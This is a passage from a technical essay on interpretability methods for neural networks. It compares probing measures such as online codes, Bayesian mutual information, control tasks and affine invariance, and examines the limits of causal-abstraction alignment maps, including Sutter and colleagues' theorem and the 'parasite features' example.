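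The variational and online codes sometimes rank representations differently. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one, at 54,300 bits against 56,800. The online code was longer for the random network, at 65,000 bits against 55,000. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Blier and Ollivier in which variational codes often gave loose bounds and online codes gave much tighter ones. This is a reason to prefer the online code when the two conflict.

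Description length was less sensitive to the probe's settings than accuracy was. On the context-free layer, all ten settings that Voita and Titov tried gave a shorter code for the real tags than for the random labels, while accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them. But all ten probes were networks with one or two hidden layers, and the researcher still has to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Code length also grows with the dataset, so code lengths are comparable only for the same labels and the same amount of data.

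### What a learner can extract from limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell define information for an observer who starts with a prior and learns from data. After N labelled examples, d_N, the observer has one set of beliefs about the label without the representation and another with it. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the two cross-entropies under the true distribution:

I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R,d_N)

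Bayesian mutual information can be negative. In one of their examples, two variables are independent, so neither holds any information about the other, but the observer wrongly expects them to match more often than not. Each variable has two equally likely values. Without the second variable, the observer's prediction of the first is 50–50, and its average log loss is 1 bit. With the second variable, the observer gives a probability of ⅔ to a match and ⅓ to a mismatch, and its average log loss rises to 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the observer's own beliefs would have led it to expect a gain of 0.082 bits.

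Processing can also add information for such an observer. Suppose every sentence has a unique number and the observer predicts tags by counting, adding one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero. The training data contain eight nouns and eight verbs. The observer has never seen a new sentence's number, so the prediction stays at 50–50 and the gain is zero. A function then replaces each number with 1 if the tag is a noun and 2 if it is a verb. For a new noun, the observer has seen eight nouns and no verbs with the value 1, so it predicts a noun with probability 9/10. The gain is now 0.85 bits, although the function only merged sentences and so can't have added mutual information.

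As the data grow, Bayesian mutual information approaches the V-information of the observer's family of probes, under some technical conditions. If the family contains the true distribution, it approaches the true mutual information. Plotted against the number of training examples, Bayesian mutual information forms a learning curve. The online code adds up the losses along such a curve, while Bayesian mutual information is the curve's value at one point and so doesn't grow without limit.

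Pimentel and Cotterell plotted these curves for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training set sizes from a single example to the full treebank. The representations included fastText vectors and random word vectors, which hold the same information about a word's tag if no two words share a vector. Probes learned much more slowly from the random vectors, but in English the random-vector curve came close to the fastText curve once there was enough data, as one would expect from two injective encodings of the same words.

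The ranking of representations can depend on the amount of data. For English dependency labels, fastText provided more information than BERT and similar models when the probe had very few examples, but less with the full treebank.

The prior matters just as much. An observer whose prior includes the RSA key could learn from ciphertext as easily as from plaintext. Pimentel and Cotterell used a broad Gaussian prior over the probe's weights. They couldn't calculate the full posterior distribution over those weights, so they replaced it with the single most probable set. Their curves therefore describe ordinary neural probes with a penalty on large weights, rather than fully Bayesian observers.

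### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word a random label. The label can be a tag or, for dependency links, one of three rules: always link the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

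An injective re-encoding can change selectivity by making words harder to identify, even if the tags don't become any easier to predict. ELMo's layers are an example:

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contextual | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second contextual | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe does worse on both tasks at the second layer than at the first, but selectivity is higher there because accuracy falls more on the random tags than on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may lead on real tags only because word identity is easier to extract from it. Conditional probing tests this by giving the probe the word at both layers. The first layer's lead shrank but didn't disappear, so the explanation seems to be partly right.

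Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object that choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorisation is a large part of knowing a language, especially in learning words. A control task also removes ambiguity, since a word such as "love" always gets the same label. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the training label for each word it has seen and the most common label for any new word.

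This is a good argument against choosing a probe by its selectivity. It is weaker against using a control task as a check, because a probe that scores 92.8% on random labels could have memorised many of the real tags too. The check can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting*, a probe based on prompting had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, at 19.80 points, although the paper's other evidence suggested that it was the most selective.

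Researchers still use control tasks, and the control labels don't have to depend on the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will help it recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The labels are shuffled separately in each part of the data, so memorising them doesn't help on the test examples and the objection about memorisation doesn't apply.

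### The result depends on the observer

Changing the family of probes can remove a difference between representations. In the three-layer example, quadratic probes, which can also use squares and products of coordinates, extract the tag from all three layers, not only the middle one. In the early layer, the product of the two coordinates is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. In the late layer, the square of the first coordinate is 4 for nouns and 1 for verbs. Even a small restriction on the probes can change the results. In the 2022 study of attention heads, forcing the matrices K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier probes, lowered the best result for English from 28 bits to 23.

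The same is true of any two injective representations. Some function converts each vector of the first into the corresponding vector of the second. If we add this function as a first step to every probe in V, the new family does exactly as well on the first representation as V does on the second. For example, probes that decrypt their input and then apply a linear probe do as well on the ciphertext as linear probes do on the plain text. Without a reason to prefer one family, no ranking of injective representations is more correct than another.

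Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, deliberately not naming a correct one. On this view, the claim "layer 9 encodes part of speech" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a family. A complete, testable version is "a linear probe can extract 3.3 bits about part of speech from layer 9". The architectural bottleneck principle instead derives the family from the network, so researchers rely less on their own judgement but still have to choose a component.

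### Choosing probes by invariance

Mutual information is invariant under every injective map, the other measures only under much smaller sets of maps:

| Measure | Maps that never change its value |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | All injective maps |
| V-information, linear or quadratic probes | Invertible affine maps (an invertible linear map plus a shift) |
| V-information, attentional probe | Invertible linear maps |
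| Bayesian mutual information, with the same Gaussian prior for every weight | Rotations and reflections |
| Online code, probes trained with Adam | Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs, averaged over random starts |

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose choosing the invariance first and deriving the probes from it. They start with two models that give the same output scores for every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix. If both matrices have full rank, the scores determine the hidden state, so each model's state is a fixed linear function of the other's, possibly with a shift if the models use bias terms. Because the models behave identically, a property that a probe finds in one should be accessible to a probe of the same kind in the other. The family of probes should therefore be closed under invertible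 affine maps.

Their second requirement is that probes be shallow, which they define as a family of scoring functions that forms a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Examples in one dimension show why:

- Shifting x² by b gives x² − 2bx + b², so x², x and 1 are enough to build every shifted or stretched version.
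- Shifting ReLU(x) moves its kink. No finite set of functions can produce kinks at every possible position.
- Shifting sin(x) only adds a multiple of cos(x), but stretching it gives sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, each of which needs a new function.

Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Moving to degree 2 raises the number of coefficients from 769 to 296,065 for a single score on a vector of 768 numbers. Lee and Kondor therefore use simpler quadratic probes, built from a few products of linear functions. On a task about agreement between tokens, a probe with one such product beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points in AUC across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

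Affine invariance alone allows many kinds of neural probe, and the theorem's limit to polynomials comes from its particular definition of shallow. ReLU networks with 100 hidden units are also closed under affine maps, because the first layer can absorb the map. The theorem excludes them only because adding two such networks can require 200 units, so the family isn't a linear space. But the simplified quadratic probes fail the same test, since adding two of them can require twice as many products. The theorem also leaves the degree open, and in the three-layer example, whether the layers differ at all depends on the degree.

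Invariance can also conflict with reliable estimation. Xu and colleagues' error bound for linear regression assumes a limit on the size of the weights. A family with limited weights isn't affine-invariant, because if every coordinate of the representation were halved, the weights would have to double to make the same predictions. In practice, the usual penalties on large weights also break invariance.

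Lee and Kondor derive the affine symmetry only for the final layer, where the next step is a linear map. In the middle of a network, shifting or stretching the vectors can change what layer normalisation and attention extract from them. The attentional probe, as the 2022 paper defines it, has no bias terms, so adding the same vector to every word's representation can change the V-information measured with it. If the model's own heads had no bias terms either, this change would count as a real difference in what they could extract under the architectural bottleneck principle, but only as an effect of the choice of coordinates under affine invariance.

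## Do interventions avoid the problem?

Since a probe can't show whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers also change the activations and check what happens to the output. Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. The researcher proposes an algorithm the network might be running, changes one of the algorithm's variables, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

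The researcher first has to find where the network stores the variable. This usually requires training a map from activations to variables, and choosing the kind of map is much like choosing a family of probes.

### Swapping one variable

One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks takes four objects as input. The first two objects form one pair and the last two form another. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, then outputs whether L and R are equal.

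An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but takes the value of one variable from another input, the source:

| | Objects | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | True | False | False |
| Source | D, E, F, F | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's L | – | False | False | True |

To do the same in a network, the researcher runs it on both inputs and applies an alignment map φ to one layer's activations. The map is an invertible function that gives the activation vector new coordinates, some reserved for L and others for R. The researcher replaces the base's L coordinates with the source's, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish its computation. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

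Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding φ, freezes the network's weights and trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Like a probe, φ is therefore trained on the correct answers.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

If φ can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interventions that use only values produced by real inputs, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. It has five assumptions:

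| Assumption | Purpose in the proof | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable | Leaves room for a separate code for every input | Texts and digital images |
| Every layer is injective on the inputs | Lets φ recover the algorithm's variables from the activations | Transformers at initialisation, almost surely, in exact arithmetic |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without ties | Lets an intervention produce any answer | Most language models, it seems, though some may be unable to rank certain tokens first |
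| The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer | Provides places for the variables | Large networks and most reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Gives the right output without an intervention | Trained networks that have learned the task |

For an algorithm whose variables all sit in one layer, the proof works roughly as follows:

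1. By injectivity, each input has its own vector. Let φ give these vectors new coordinates so that every single coordinate identifies the input.
2. The coordinate reserved for L now determines the input, and therefore L. The remaining coordinates determine the input too.
3. After a swap, the L coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine the algorithm's answer.
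4. No real input produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. Choose activations from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Uncountably many activations lead to each answer, while there are only countably many mixtures. Each mixture can therefore have its own activations, which keeps φ invertible.

Here the map identifies the two inputs, looks up the answer the algorithm would give, and selects activations that produce that answer. The network contributes little beyond having different activations for different inputs and being able to produce every answer.

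The first two steps rely on injectivity. Sutter and colleagues trace the assumption to the 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers. For transformers, Sutter and colleagues need injectivity only for all of a layer's activations together, not for a single word's vector.

Without injectivity, the theorem can fail. Suppose a layer keeps only the final answer, so all inputs with the same answer have the same vector. The network can still solve the task, but the base and source in the first table have identical vectors. Swapping coordinates between them changes nothing, so the output stays false when the algorithm predicts true. If L and R are independent and each is true half the time, no alignment map at this layer can exceed 50% accuracy. Full injectivity is again more than necessary, because for this algorithm the layer only has to preserve L and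 R.

The proof has a gap for algorithms with variables in several layers. It applies injectivity to vectors that earlier interventions create, but the assumption covers only vectors that inputs produce. In networks with analytic activation functions, the free choice in step 4 should be enough to keep the vectors created by interventions distinct as well.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

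Sutter and colleagues compared linear alignment maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, with non-linear ones built from invertible neural networks. For the task with four objects, they trained networks with three layers of 16 units, which solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents the two variables separately there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

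The second task used Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If an intervention changes this variable, the model should predict the other name.

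Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The alignment was less accurate for the trained versions of the two smaller models, possibly because training had made their states harder for the map to separate.

The fifth assumption is false for a random model, so the theorem doesn't predict these results. They still make sense, because the score measures the output after an intervention. If the model's state identifies the text, the map can compute who gave what to whom and set activations that produce the right name. In the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, which would be consistent with the map itself learning the task.

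Linear maps were much less successful on untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and linear maps came close to that only for the fully trained model. Training therefore made the variable easier to find and change, much as it makes properties easier for a linear probe to extract. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may have learned part of the task.

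### What the maps learn from limited data

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and such a map may be impossible to learn. One of the algorithms for the four-object task copies the first object into a variable, and non-linear maps scored about 50% on it. With 1,000 training interventions, they could reach more than 99% on those interventions, but with 1.28 million they never exceeded 55% even on the training data.

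Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs in any of ten runs, so collisions don't explain this failure. But the smallest distance they measured between third-layer states was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.085 between inputs. The first object is probably still recoverable in principle, but a map of limited size can't separate so many nearby states.

The maps for random Pythia models can't have been pure lookup tables, because they also worked on texts outside the training data. But the training and test texts shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the two sets, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

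This is the best evidence in the paper that an alignment can reveal something about training. Injectivity guarantees that a random model's state identifies a new name, but not that a map trained on other names will work on the new one. The trained model seems to store the order of the names in a way that carries over to new names. The comparison covers only one task and one model size, and a better-trained map might still succeed on the random model.

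In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also recommend studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. Geiger and Icard helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks. The paper connects the choice of maps to an older philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's, and critics argued that this made the requirement trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose rules for mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

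Another proposal is to take the algorithms from linguistics. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues for the problem that alignment maps are "almost unconstrained", and suggests using phonological rules and syntactic dependencies as templates. This may lead to better hypotheses, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem covers every algorithm for a task, including those that linguists have good reasons to propose.

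### Do linear maps solve the problem?

The theorem no longer applies if φ is restricted to linear functions, because a linear map can't send every mixture of two inputs to its required output. An alignment can then fail, so a successful one is more informative.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on two networks trained to use different algorithms for the same task, which combines three equalities with "and" and "or". At the layer where training had placed the variables, linear maps scored about 100% for each network's correct algorithm. For the wrong algorithm, they scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% for both algorithms in both networks.

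Linear maps gave the right answer here, but the test favoured them. Training had put each variable into its own set of neurons, so even a map that leaves the activations unchanged could isolate it. In an ordinary network, researchers don't know in advance whether the variables are arranged so simply.

Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that show why the choice of maps matters. Both solve a version of the four-object task, but one stores L and R while the other stores L and the final answer. R is true exactly when L and the final answer agree, so an invertible function converts the second circuit's variables into the first's. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, this function has to multiply L by the answer, which no linear map can do. The second circuit therefore counts as computing R if maps are unrestricted, but not if they must be linear.

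The linear restriction therefore assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. If a linear alignment fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may encode the variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, which they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

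A successful linear alignment can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but does not affect any later computation. Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be the model's coordinate for grammatical number, and suppose the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, with n = −0.5.

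If we now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, one of them becomes (g + n)/√2. Copying this coordinate from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves (g, n) from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). Because n is now positive, the model writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model never uses g. This happens because the rotated coordinate combines g, which distinguishes the inputs, with the unrelated n, which controls the output. *Parasite Features* gives this kind of false discovery its name.

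In this small example, more varied tests would expose the mistake. Swapping the coordinate between two "woman" sentences changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the false algorithm predicts "are". But *Parasite Features* also reports such features in pretrained models, for syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

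Critics of causal abstraction disagree with some of its defenders about which interventions are legitimate. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change the output through a normally inactive direction, creating the illusion that the researcher has found the variable. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't a problem in itself. The example in *Parasite Features* is harder to defend this way, because the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, and the error is in linking that direction to gender.
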